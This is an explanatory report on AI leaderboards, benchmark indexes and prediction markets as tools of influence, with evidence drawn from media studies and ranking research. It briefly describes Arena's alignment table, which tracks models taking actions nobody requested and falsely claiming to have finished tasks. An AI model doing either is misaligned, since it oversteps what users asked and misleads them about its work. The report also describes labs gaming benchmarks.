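# Public AI rankings and leaderboards as instruments of influence

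## What AI rankings are and how they can be used for influence

An AI ranking is a public list that puts AI models, or the companies that build them (known in the field as labs), in order. Most rankings cover large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Buyers use rankings to choose products, journalists use them to see who is ahead, and researchers use them to see which methods work. This gives people reasons to care about a model's position for its own sake, and that position can change even when the model doesn't.

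Readers of AI news see three kinds of rankings: leaderboards based on users' votes, tables of test scores, and prediction markets on which company leads.

### Leaderboards built on votes

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by score. Its publisher updates it as new models arrive. The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. It became a company in April 2025.

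A visitor to the site types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, so a voter cannot reward a brand, and Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast after the names appear do not count. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by the founders Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, explains that they asked for comparisons instead of marks because a large crowd will not share one grading standard. They also filter out conversations that mention a model's name.

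To get from millions of votes to one list, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every AI model a single number for strength, and the difference between two numbers fixes how often one model should beat the other. If the strengths of models A and B are a and b, then

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Software searches for the set of model strengths that makes the votes people cast most probable. *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, was using this method to replace Elo, the chess rating system it had started with. Elo gives recent games more weight, which suits chess because players' skill changes over time. Most AI models stay fixed, so the order of the votes should not matter.

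Arena stretches the strengths onto a scale that chess players would recognise. The logarithm has base 10 and the scale factor is 400, as the blogger realcwl sets out, so a model whose score is d points higher than another's beats it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that the first-placed model on Arena had a 58% win rate against the model in 20th place. Users comparing the two would have preferred the lower-ranked model about four times in ten. The 19 places between them amounted to about 56 points (400 × log₁₀(58/42)).

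The top models' scores were still close on 22 November 2026. Arena's text leaderboard that day ranked 427 models on 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, seven ahead of second place and 34 ahead of fifteenth. By the formula above, a seven-point lead means a 51% win rate and a 34-point lead means 55%. The models in third and fourth place both had 1,512 points.

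Chance can easily reorder models this close together. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the table, and typically has more. With 1,000 votes and a win rate near one half, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way, or roughly 22 points of score, which is more than the 20 points that separated first place from fifth. Arena shows leading models to voters more often, which narrows their margins but does not remove the problem. In the sample output that accompanies *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, the margins of the models in fourth to eighth place all overlap.

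A model's rank also depends on which other models are in the table. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recomputed a vote-based ranking with and without particular models and found that including one of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, moved six others up by one to three places.

### Test tables and composite indexes

The older way to compare models is to test them all on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Any one benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities, so some publishers average several into a composite index.

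The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes one of the most prominent AI rankings, the Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories, each worth 25% of the total: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Coding's 25% is split between a test of changes to open-source software (15%) and a test of command-line tasks (10%). Raschka, who writes about machine learning, reports that the model Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general, which average to its published total of 26.0.

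Artificial Analysis calculates the total with a public formula and no votes, but choosing the tests and weights requires judgement. If it had put half the weight on knowledge work and split the rest evenly, Mistral's model would have scored 30.9. With half the weight on science, the model would have scored 21.7. Either weighting would be defensible for some buyers.

Publishers change the tests behind their rankings. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that with version 4.0 the company moved away from knowledge tests that had become too easy and towards harder business tasks. The change is sensible, but it also favours labs whose models are good at business tasks. Artificial Analysis warns that the index may not suit every use, but rates it above every other metric for comparing language models.

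The top ranks in benchmark tables are fragile, as they are on Arena. *AI Cartography* (2026) compares the reported ranks on a large benchmark leaderboard with ranks recalculated after a statistical correction for noise. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one of the models in the top 1% did. Readers can therefore use such tables to find good models, but not to reliably pick out the best one, which is the result that makes headlines.

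### Prediction markets

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. If a contract that pays a dollar if Google comes first trades at 60 cents, the price implies a probability of about 60%. Polymarket and Kalshi, the two most relevant exchanges here, offer contracts on which company will have the top AI model on a given date.

The exchanges use leaderboards to determine which model is "top". Polymarket's contract for the end of 2026 settles on Arena's text ranking, according to the terms on the data site Struct. One Kalshi contract settles on the coding average from LiveBench, a benchmark whose maintainers periodically rewrite the questions so that models cannot simply memorise the answers.

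The price is therefore a forecast of the leaderboard, and a less direct measure of model quality than the leaderboard itself. Forecasts of the same leaderboard can differ widely. When the Taiwanese news service 商傳媒 covered the LiveBench contract in *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026), traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, while the median forecast from a panel of eight experts gave Anthropic 35.0% and OpenAI 36.7%.

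### Measurement and influence

People use a ranking for measurement when they consult it to find out how good the models are, and they want it to be accurate regardless of which model comes first. They use it for influence when they publish it, cite it or try to change its results in order to affect what others believe or do. Accuracy still matters to them, because others will ignore a ranking they know is wrong, but a small error in their own favour would do them no harm.

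The distinction applies to how a ranking is used, and the same table can be used both ways at once. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite their Arena ranks in launch announcements. The rank may be correct, and customers learn something from it, but the lab publishes it because it helps sales. A lab that ranks sixth therefore has reason to look for a different table to cite.

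Arena's alignment ranking is harder to classify because it can both measure models and influence the labs that make them. In October 2026 the company added a table of how faithfully models do what users ask. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) that the table covers actions nobody requested, statements or facts attributed to the wrong source, and false claims to have finished a task. Arena presents itself as a neutral third party that measures how AI behaves in real use, but a public table of false claims also gives every lab on it a reason to reduce them. Arena is open about having that kind of effect. LMArena had earlier told its users that their votes had "already changed how models are trained" and which ones labs release.

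Traders who buy a contract because they know something add information to its price. Once they hold the contract, they also want the price, or the leaderboard it depends on, to move in their favor.

### Improvement, gaming and steering

People tend to change what they do when they know they are being measured. Sociologists call this reactivity, and the term covers both good and bad responses. For example, a lab may fix its model's faults after a poor score, or it may train the model on the test questions.

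Fixing the faults that a leaderboard exposes improves an AI system, even when the lab only wants a higher rank. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) contains a mathematical model of labs with this motive, in which the money they spend on various capabilities produces real improvement. However, ranking all the labs by the same measure can lead them to invest in the same capabilities, which makes their systems more alike.

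Gaming a ranking means raising a score or rank without improving the quality it stands for. Examples include training a model on the test questions and entering several copies of one model in the hope that one gets lucky. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports that seven of the eight computer scientists interviewed knew of benchmark gaming, but the sample is small, and knowing of a practice is weak evidence of how common it is.

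The two can be hard to tell apart. Suppose a lab trains its model to write longer and more neatly formatted answers because voters like them. The model has improved for users who share the voters' taste, but it may not have improved for users who want correct answers. Arena offers a statistical adjustment for such features, called "style control", so a model can rank differently with and without it.

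Steering is influence by the publisher, which may choose what to measure partly because of what it wants labs to do, as one might with a ranking of safety or honesty. This doesn't corrupt the measure, but a reader who takes the table for a neutral report will miss the influence. Labs can respond by actually improving or by gaming the new table.

Gaming a ranking makes it less informative to readers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less accurate when it is used as a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. High scores come mostly from good models until labs start aiming for them. Some high scores then come from work that helps only on the test, so buyers can learn less from the same score, though they may still learn a good deal.

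### The claim and the people with a stake in it

The claim that AI rankings work as instruments of influence, and that people exploit them as such, is a chain of four links:

1. Rankings draw attention.
2. Attention is worth something to those who get it.
3. Participants can move a rank more cheaply than they can raise quality.
4. Participants do move it.

Every step in this chain is necessary. Nobody would bother to move a rank if attention brought in no money or standing, and labs would build a better model instead if that were no harder than moving a rank. A publisher can steer labs under fewer conditions, since the labs only have to notice its ranking, care about it and respond.

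Labs have the most obvious stake in rankings because they want customers, followed closely by investors. Hays and colleagues describe arena rankings as a signal that consumers, investors and technology companies all treat as credible. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by Arena scores, though this was an observer's impression, not an estimate. Traders also bet on the rankings, and some may work at the labs. Rocket Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI—And Other Prediction Market Bets* describes companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information.

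Operating a ranking has become a business. Arena sells detailed evaluations to labs and other companies, including some that it ranks. The Next Web reported that annualized revenue from these sales had reached $100 million by June 2026, up from $30 million in December. In October the company raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家. Selling to companies it ranks gives Arena a clear conflict of interest, though a limited one, because it would have little to sell if nobody trusted its leaderboard. Advocates usually want something other than money. A group that thinks labs are too careless or secretive can rank them on safety or openness and hope to embarrass those near the bottom.

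### What kinds of evidence can test the claim

Media studies can test whether rankings draw attention by tracking what the press covers and what its audience then considers important. They do not show whether that attention leads to sales, since a reader who has heard of a model may not buy it.

Economists estimate the value of attention using natural experiments, in which a rank changed for a reason unrelated to quality, such as a rounding rule. If sales jump when the rank changes, the new rank is probably the cause. These cases are easier to find in older markets than in AI, so applying the results to AI requires an argument that they hold there too.

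Formal models and simulated attacks can help show whether it is easier to change a model's rank than to improve the model. Hays and colleagues prove that under Arena's method a lab can gain by entering clones (identical or nearly identical copies of a model), and they measure the gain in simulations fitted to Arena's data. This kind of work shows what a lab could do, but cannot show that any lab has done it.

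Evidence of what participants have done comes from audits, case reports and trading records, along with the much longer histories of university rankings and credit ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) audited Arena and criticised, among other things, the private testing that lets a lab try several versions and release the best. An audit can reveal a pattern of conduct, but seldom the intention behind it. Case reports often do reveal intention, but they cover only the episodes that somebody caught, so they can't show how often such conduct occurs.

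Detecting steering requires comparing the conduct of labs or other ranked organisations before and after a ranking appeared. But they might have changed their conduct anyway, particularly if the publisher drew up the ranking when public pressure was already rising.

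## Media studies of how coverage directs attention

Rankings can reach the public through journalists, whose reports then affect which subjects people consider important. Media researchers have studied this effect of news coverage, called agenda-setting, for over fifty years. They know much less about how journalists report on rankings, at least AI rankings.

### The theory and its founding study

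Studies of how coverage directs attention build on *Public Opinion* (1922), in which the American journalist Walter Lippmann argued that people rely on mental pictures of public affairs because they cannot observe most of them directly. The press provides much of the material for those pictures. Lippmann compared it to a searchlight moving restlessly from one episode to another. In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen gave the best-known statement of the idea, writing that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful" in telling them what to think about.

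Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested whether news coverage directs voters' attention in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters, chosen because they seemed most open to campaign news, which issues mattered most. They also counted the stories on each issue in the newspapers, magazines and television news that people in the town used. The ranking of issues by coverage matched the ranking by voters' concern almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.97 for prominent stories. Montgomery College's *Agenda Setting Theory* credits the pair with the first empirical evidence of the media's influence on the public agenda.

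A correlation that high is less impressive when it covers only five broad issues in one town. It also can't establish that coverage influenced voters. Editors may print stories about crime because their readers already worry about it, or crime may have risen and both newspapers and voters are responding to the increase. The second possibility is the strongest objection to agenda-setting, and more correlations of the same kind do little to answer it.

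Wanta and Ghanem (2007) combined 90 studies of agenda-setting, the theory that media coverage influences which issues the public considers important, and found an average correlation of about 0.53. Geiß (2022), in *A Matter of Perspective?*, reports that studies comparing whole lists of issues consistently support the theory, while studies that follow single issues over time, or compare individuals, give mixed results. Geiß then tested the theory in 20 ways on data from the German elections of 2009, 2013 and 2017. All 20 tests supported it, but they are not independent because they use the same data. The size of the effect depended heavily on the method, and the tests on individuals found weaker effects in the later elections. The surveys used in such studies also rely on people's own accounts of what news they follow, and Bartels (1993), in *Messages Received*, warns that errors in these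 accounts can create correlations where there is no effect.

### Experiments that changed the news

Researchers can avoid this objection by changing the coverage while leaving events alone. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder (1982) did this in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. They paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, $20 each to watch newscasts over four days. Participants believed they were watching the previous evening's network news, but the researchers had spliced in older stories about a chosen problem, usually cutting something else to make room. Participants rated the importance of national problems before the first broadcast and again a day after the last one.

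In the first experiment, 13 people saw about 18 minutes of stories on weaknesses in American defence, and 15 people saw none. Defence rose from sixth to second in the first group's ranking of eight problems and did not move in the other group's. The groups differed by only about 1.7 points on the underlying 4-to-20 scale. A small change in concern moved defence past several other problems, much as a few points can move a model up the Arena table.

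In a second experiment, with 44 people, coverage moved pollution from fifth to second in participants' rankings and defence from sixth to fourth. Stories about inflation had no effect, which the researchers attribute to existing concern, since participants had already given inflation an average of 18.5 out of 20.

These samples are tiny, and they provide less information than the number of participants suggests. Iyengar and colleagues assigned whole viewing sessions of five to ten people to each version of the news, and people in the same session could talk to each other. Each version was therefore seen by only about three independent groups. The experiments also do not show how long the effect lasts beyond a day.

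The studies offer some evidence on who is most easily influenced. Participants who knew more about politics argued with the stories more, and those who argued more changed their priorities less. If AI news works the same way, reports about leaderboards should have more effect on casual followers than on engineers who test the models themselves.

The edited newscasts also affected how viewers judged Jimmy Carter, who had just lost the presidency. In the second experiment, the correlation between viewers' ratings of Carter's defence record and of his overall performance was 0.88 among those who saw the defence stories and 0.53 among the rest. Psychologists call this effect priming, in which people judge by the standard of what they have recently heard about. Repeated stories about which lab ranks first might similarly lead readers to judge labs by rank and give less thought to price or safety.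 This is a guess, because the experiment concerned a president and not companies, but it fits the direction of the field. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes how the field expanded from the prominence of issues to the prominence of particular attributes of issues and candidates.

King, Schneer and White (2017) ran a much larger experiment with real news, reported in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*. They recruited 48 mostly small American outlets, 33 of which took part in the main trials. For each trial, two to five outlets agreed to write about one subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or climate. The researchers chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly picked one for the outlets to publish in. They then compared how many Twitter posts there were about the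 whole policy area in each week.

Across 35 trials, the articles raised the number of posts by 19.4% on the first day, and the effect faded to about zero by the sixth. The researchers emphasise that the extra posts over the week equalled 62.7% of an average day's volume. This increase was about 13,000 posts, or 10.4% of the week's volume. The number of different authors also rose, by 23.9% on the first day.

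The random draw is a good answer to the objection about events, because it has no connection with what happens in the world that week. Coverage has an effect of its own, though events may well have a larger one. But the researchers chose weeks they expected to be quiet, and the outlets wrote stories that could wait, whereas AI companies often release models within days of each other. Posting about a subject is also not quite the same as thinking it important.

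### Why a ranking is easy to report

If coverage directs attention, anyone who can influence coverage can direct attention too. Some of that influence comes from other journalists. The University of Colorado Boulder describes a long period in which reporters around the United States took their cues from *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. In *Networks, Big Data, and Intermedia Agenda Setting*, Vargo and Guo (2017) found that by 2015 the two papers were more likely to follow online partisan media than to lead them, and that outlets' agendas were very similar. "Follow" here refers only to timing, and a small site may simply publish sooner on a topic that everyone was going to cover. Still, a ranking that gets into a few well-read outlets has a fair chance of spreading to others.

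The communication scholar Oscar Gandy argued in *Beyond Agenda Setting* (1982) that sources outside journalism have influence because reporting is expensive. Finding and checking facts takes time, so a source who provides usable material makes one story cheaper to produce than others. Gandy called such material an information subsidy. Common examples are press releases, briefings and ready-made statistics. The source pays to produce the material in return for some influence over what becomes news. Reporters can still check or discard it, but checking uses up the time they saved.

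Leaderboards suit news coverage very well. A reporter can cite a number with little technical explanation, regular changes in the rankings often provide something new to report, and the headline can name the winner. Prediction-market odds, which the press also cites, have the same advantages. Testing the models instead would take the reporter days and some expertise. A rank also looks more independent than a lab's praise of its own model because the leaderboard's publisher is separate from the lab, even when the reporter found the rank in the lab's launch announcement.

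The subsidy leaves out the uncertainty. Google's lead on Arena in November 2026 was barely more than a tie, but "Google leads" is as short and simple a headline as it would be with a 100-point lead.

Gandy's theory explains why reporters would use rankings, but not how much they do. Scientific publishing offers a rough comparison. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) reports that papers in the 50 top-ranked journals are almost seven times as likely as the average paper to get mainstream news coverage. Some of that difference must come from the papers themselves, since leading journals try to select important work.

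AI coverage also depends on rather few people. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites research on three decades of American and British coverage, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to such experts. It also cites a sample of 3,098 articles from four outlets, more than 200 of them written by one journalist, Cade Metz. An analysis of six British outlets, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024), found that industry led the debate in the news, ahead of academic studies and political speeches. A lab announcing a new rank already has reporters' attention, which makes it harder to tell how much attention the rank itself adds.

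### Leaderboards and races in AI news

A limited search found no count of how often AI news cites leaderboards or presents AI development as a race. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that large-scale research on how people discuss AI is still fairly sparse, and what exists mostly concerns other topics. For example, the studies of news coverage summarised in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) deal mainly with tone and topic. One of them found that 86% of 2,240 articles in three German newspapers framed AI positively, but this figure does not show whether the articles ranked anyone.

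The closest evidence weighs slightly against the idea that American readers get mostly stories about a contest. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to extract the implied lesson of 8,924 articles about AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles emphasised risk and scepticism more than the others did, and competitiveness less. But a story's lesson differs from its plot. An article about Google overtaking OpenAI could easily end with a warning about haste, and Piper and Pearman would then have recorded its lesson as caution. Their data also end before Arena became a company.

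Writers on AI policy say more about races, mostly between countries. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American politicians invoke a race with China as a reason to regulate AI lightly, and gives Senator Ted Cruz as an example. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the stronger forms of this story come almost entirely from the West, often from people who stand to gain by it. The critic says the real race is among companies based mainly in the United States. A leaderboard can illustrate either version, depending on whether the reporter groups the models by country or by company. However, these arguments about political rhetoric do not show how much of it reaches the news or how often a leaderboard supports it.

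Even a good count of articles would face the old objection that events may explain the coverage. A model usually enters a leaderboard around the time of its release, and the release is news whether or not the model comes first. If more articles cover a lab in the week it takes the lead, they may be about its new product. Rank changes that occur without a release, such as when a publisher revises its formula, would be more useful. If coverage of a lab rose then, the ranking would be the likely reason.

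### Attention, opinion and purchases

Agenda-setting research began partly because researchers had found little evidence of persuasion. Iyengar and colleagues recount that work from the 1940s onwards suggested that propaganda mostly reinforced people's existing preferences, so scholars turned to the media's influence on what people think about. The theory therefore gives no reason to assume that people will like a lab that is in the news.

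More recent experiments show that news stories can change readers' factual beliefs with little effect on their opinions. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with the German news site Focus Online and about 15,000 of its readers. Volunteers browsed a copy of the home page on which the researchers had placed either a true story or a false one. Afterwards, 68.5% of readers who saw a true report that crime had fallen said that it had fallen, compared with 35.2% of those who saw a false report that it had risen. Yet the stories had almost no effect on how safe readers felt at night, or on whether they supported facial recognition in public places. Experiments on unemployment, renewable energy and the gender pay gap showed the same pattern.

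By analogy, someone who reads that Gemini is first on Arena will probably know it afterwards but may be no keener to use it. Rankings may, however, persuade more than these results suggest. Readers saw one page and answered at once, so the experiments could not detect opinions that form slowly. Many people also have firmer views about crime than about language models, and "this model is ranked first" is much closer to "this model is the best" than a crime statistic is to a view on facial recognition.

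In the same experiments, the crime story still affected readers' answers when it appeared as sponsored content from an outlet that the researchers had invented. The gap in correct answers between the true and false versions was 23.7 percentage points, compared with 33.3 when the story appeared as the site's own news. *Influence of Unknown Media on Public Opinion* finds that unfamiliar outlets can influence opinions about as much as established ones if people see their coverage, though people tend to avoid it. A new AI ranking with no track record might therefore be nearly as influential as Arena once a newspaper had reprinted it.

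King, Schneer and White also found that the balance of views on Twitter shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the position taken in the articles, although people who already agreed may just have become more willing to post. None of these experiments tracked purchases, but economists have measured the effect of rank on applications and sales in other markets.

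## Natural experiments on what a higher rank is worth

A college ranked fifth gets more applications than one ranked fiftieth, but it would probably get more even without a published ranking. It is usually richer and better known, which helps both its rank and its appeal. Good AI models likewise tend to rank high and win customers, so a correlation between rank and sales is weak evidence of the rank's own effect. To measure that effect, researchers need cases where a rank changed without a change in quality, or where institutions of similar quality received noticeably different ranks.

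Ignoring the problem can produce large errors. *Perceptions of Institutional Quality* (Meyer, Hanson and Hickman, 2017) studied the college rankings of the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*. When plotted against rank, applications dropped just below 50th place by about 17% for universities and 34% for liberal arts colleges, which are smaller and mostly teach undergraduates. When the paper accounted for each college's applications in the previous year and other factors, the drop shrank to between 2% and 6%. The smaller drop is the better estimate of the effect of one year's rank, but it leaves out any advantage a college has built up over many years near the top.

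### College applications

*U.S. News* sometimes changes its formula, which moves colleges up or down even though nothing has changed on campus. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) used these changes to estimate the effect of rank alone. When the magazine printed explicit ranks, a college that rose by one place received about 1% more applications.

They also looked at colleges that the magazine listed alphabetically instead of by rank. In these lists, a college's underlying rank had no effect on applications, even though readers had data on quality and an explanation of the ranking method. This is strong evidence that the printed order matters. If applicants had learned about quality elsewhere and the ranking merely matched their views, applications should have followed underlying rank in both kinds of list. However, the comparison is imperfect because *U.S. News* has generally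 used alphabetical lists for lower-ranked colleges, where applicants may care less about exact order.

Reaching the top group may be worth more than rising within it. Bowman and Bastedo (2009), in *Getting on the Front Page*, followed 56 universities and 56 liberal arts colleges that appeared on the front page of the rankings at some time between 1997 and 2004. For most of that period, the front page listed the top 50. They compared each institution with itself in other years, so lasting differences in wealth or fame could not affect the result. In the year after an institution reached the front page, applications rose by 3.9% and its acceptance rate fell by 3.6 percentage points. For liberal arts colleges alone, applications rose by 9.6%.

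Among colleges in the top 25, each one-place rise brought 0.95% more applications, close to Luca and Smith's figure. For colleges ranked 26th to 50th, moving up had no detectable effect on applications.

The front-page figures are uncertain because only nine universities and 15 liberal arts colleges moved on or off the page during the study. For universities alone, the effect on applications was not significant. A college may also have reached the front page because it had improved. Bowman and Bastedo controlled for tuition fees, spending on teaching and the make-up of the student body, but Meyer and colleagues point out that the study had no continuous measure of quality for colleges outside the top 50.

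Meyer and colleagues could use a regression discontinuity design because from 2004 the magazine ranked many more colleges and printed a quality score from 0 to 100 beside each rank. This design compares cases just either side of a cut-off, on the assumption that they are otherwise nearly alike. The cut-off was the page break that always followed the 50th-ranked college in the printed guide. Applications dropped suddenly at the break, but quality scores did not. The drop in applications was 4.5% to 6% in estimates that concentrated on colleges near the cut-off, and about 2% in estimates from the whole sample of 2,613 college-years.

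The page break seems to be part of the reason. The drop was larger in the earlier years, when more people used the printed guide, and no similar drop appeared at 10th place, though few colleges crossed that line. But the estimates are imprecise. One of the main ones, a fall of 4.9% with a standard error of 2.6 points, is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a fall of about 10%.

Extra applications also don't necessarily bring extra income, because a selective college has a fixed number of places and mostly gains by turning more people away. Bowman and Bastedo found that being on the front page had no significant effect on the share of admitted students who enrolled.

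### Hospital patients

Hospital rankings are a better test of whether rank brings in paying customers. *U.S. News* ranks the top 40 to 50 American hospitals in each of several specialties, such as cancer or heart disease, and prints a percentage score beside each rank. Pope (2008), in *Reacting to Rankings*, matched these lists to the records of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Medicare patients are fairly free to choose their hospital, and Medicare pays fixed prices, so a hospital could not charge them more when its rank improved.

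When a hospital rose one place nationally in a specialty, it treated 0.88% more non-emergency patients in that specialty, and its revenue from them rose by a similar proportion. Overtaking another ranked hospital in the same state was associated with a 6.8% increase. Much of the difference arises because moving up one place within a state usually means moving up several places nationally, but patients also tend to choose among hospitals near home.

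Pope's main concern was that a hospital might open a new cancer wing, which would improve its rank and attract patients who had never seen the ranking. Three checks address this:

- **Emergency patients.** People in an ambulance rarely consult a magazine, and Pope found no significant effect of rank on their numbers. This makes general growth in a hospital or its neighbourhood an unlikely explanation. It is less help with the cancer wing, which might attract only patients who plan their treatment.
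- **Next year's rank.** The magazine's data were one to three years old by publication. If patients had noticed the improvement directly, their numbers should have risen before the new rank came out. Pope found no significant rise, although the estimate for patient numbers was not zero: it was somewhat under half the size of the effect after publication.
- **The printed score.** Pope controlled for the percentage score and found that rank still had about the same effect.

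The last check is the most persuasive, and Pope illustrates it with two Californian hospitals. In 1997 the University of California's hospital in San Francisco ranked sixth for digestive disorders and its Los Angeles counterpart seventh. A year later San Francisco's score had slipped and it ranked eighth, behind Los Angeles. Between 2002 and 2003 the gap between their scores changed by the same amount, but their ranks stayed the same. Patients who cared about quality should have responded equally to both changes, whereas patients who looked only at rank would have responded only to the first. Results across the whole sample fit the rank-only explanation better, so people seem to have made little use of the scores, although these were more informative than the ranks and appeared on the same page.

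Pope found that reputation among the surveyed doctors explained over 95% of the variation in *U.S. News* scores in 2000, and death rates less than 1%, although the magazine said that a third of each score came from the survey, a third from death rates and a third from other data. A rank can therefore be valuable even when it mostly reflects what people in the field already think.

The average hospital in the sample moved by about 5.5 places a year, enough to shift roughly 5% of its non-emergency Medicare patients in a specialty. Pope estimates that between 1993 and 2004 the rankings redirected over 15,000 Medicare patients and $750 million in revenue nationwide. These totals are rough because they are extrapolated from about a tenth of the rankings, and nearly half of the observations come from California. The study also cannot distinguish patients who read the magazine from patients referred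 by doctors who read it. The hospital gains the same revenue either way, just as an AI lab would benefit equally whether a ranking persuaded a company's head of software or its staff.

### Songs with false popularity

These studies follow customers for about a year after a rank changes. They do not show whether an undeserved rank can sustain itself, which matters to anyone thinking of faking one. A group of sociologists studied this directly by building a small market where they controlled the rankings.

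Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. About a fifth saw only the names of the bands and songs, and their choices served as a measure of each song's quality. The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where visitors also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero, so each world was a separate run of the same market.

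In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, much like a leaderboard. Download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, and the same song did well in one world and poorly in another. Both effects were stronger with the ranked column. The best songs still rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but songs in between could end up almost anywhere.

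In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts then inverted the songs' true popularity, so that the least popular appeared to be the most popular, and showed this false ranking to some of 12,207 new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The ranking as a whole did not stay inverted, however, partly because the very best songs regained their popularity. People also downloaded fewer songs, presumably because the false ranking led them to worse ones.

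The reanalysis in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012) modelled each visitor as making two decisions, first whether to listen to a song and then whether to download it. It suggests that other people's choices affected only the decision to listen. If buyers of AI behave similarly, a high rank makes them more likely to try a model, but whether they keep it depends on how well it performs.

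*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes one way a better product can overtake a more popular one. Some people ignore the crowd and choose the better product, their choices give others a reason to do the same, and eventually it takes the lead. But this takes time, and labs replace their models every few months, so even a brief false lead could cover most of a model's commercial life.

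On the music site, every download moved a song further up the list, so false popularity led to more downloads and a still higher position. Arena's votes are blind, so a model gains no votes from being popular. A false Arena rank might bring in business, but that business would not help maintain the rank. Tables that order models by downloads or usage can reinforce a false rank as the music site did.

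### Ratings with legal force

Some rankings are valuable because a rule requires people to act on them. American regulations have long used credit ratings to determine which bonds certain investors, such as insurers, can hold or how much capital they must keep against them. The regulations relied only on ratings from agencies that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had certified.

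In February 2003 the commission certified a fourth agency, Dominion Bond Rating Service of Canada. *Do Regulations Based on Credit Ratings Affect a Firm's Cost of Capital?* (Kisgen and Strahan, 2010) studies the effect of this change. Certification gave Dominion's ratings legal weight. It gave investors no new information about any particular borrower, because Dominion had already been rating these companies. Afterwards bond yields, the returns investors demand for lending, moved in the direction of Dominion's rating relative to the other agencies' ratings. A rating one notch better than the others was associated with a yield 0.39 percentage points lower. On $100 million of debt, that would save a company $390,000 a year.

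Kisgen and Strahan's findings suggest that regulation was the main cause. The effect on yields came mainly from favourable ratings, and it was larger near the boundary of "investment grade", where many of the rules apply. If investors had simply trusted Dominion more once it had official approval, its unfavourable ratings should have raised yields about as much as its favourable ones lowered them.

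The bond result does not show what an Arena rank is worth, because Arena's table has no comparable legal force and a customer who prefers the model in 40th place is free to buy it. The college and hospital studies are closer, because applicants and patients could also ignore the rankings, though many did not. A government or large company could impose a binding rule of its own, for example by buying only the top ten models on some leaderboard. Tenth place would then be worth much more than eleventh, even if the two models were very similar.

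### What an AI rank is worth

The evidence for AI itself is much weaker. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a paper on manipulation, mentions in passing in its introduction that leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. It cites earlier work for this but gives no figure. The correlation does not show that the rank itself attracts customers.

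The figure of about 1% per place, which Luca and Smith, Bowman and Bastedo, and Pope all found in some form, may not apply to AI. Their agreement is encouraging, but two of the three studied the same college rankings, and all three studied rankings from the same magazine. The AI market also differs in ways that could make a higher rank worth either less or more. A programmer can test three models in an afternoon, and so needs a ranking less than a patient who can't try several hospitals before choosing one. But switching to the top model is often easy, so a customer who follows the ranking can act on it at once. A lab can also usually serve extra customers more easily than a college can add places, which makes each extra customer worth more.

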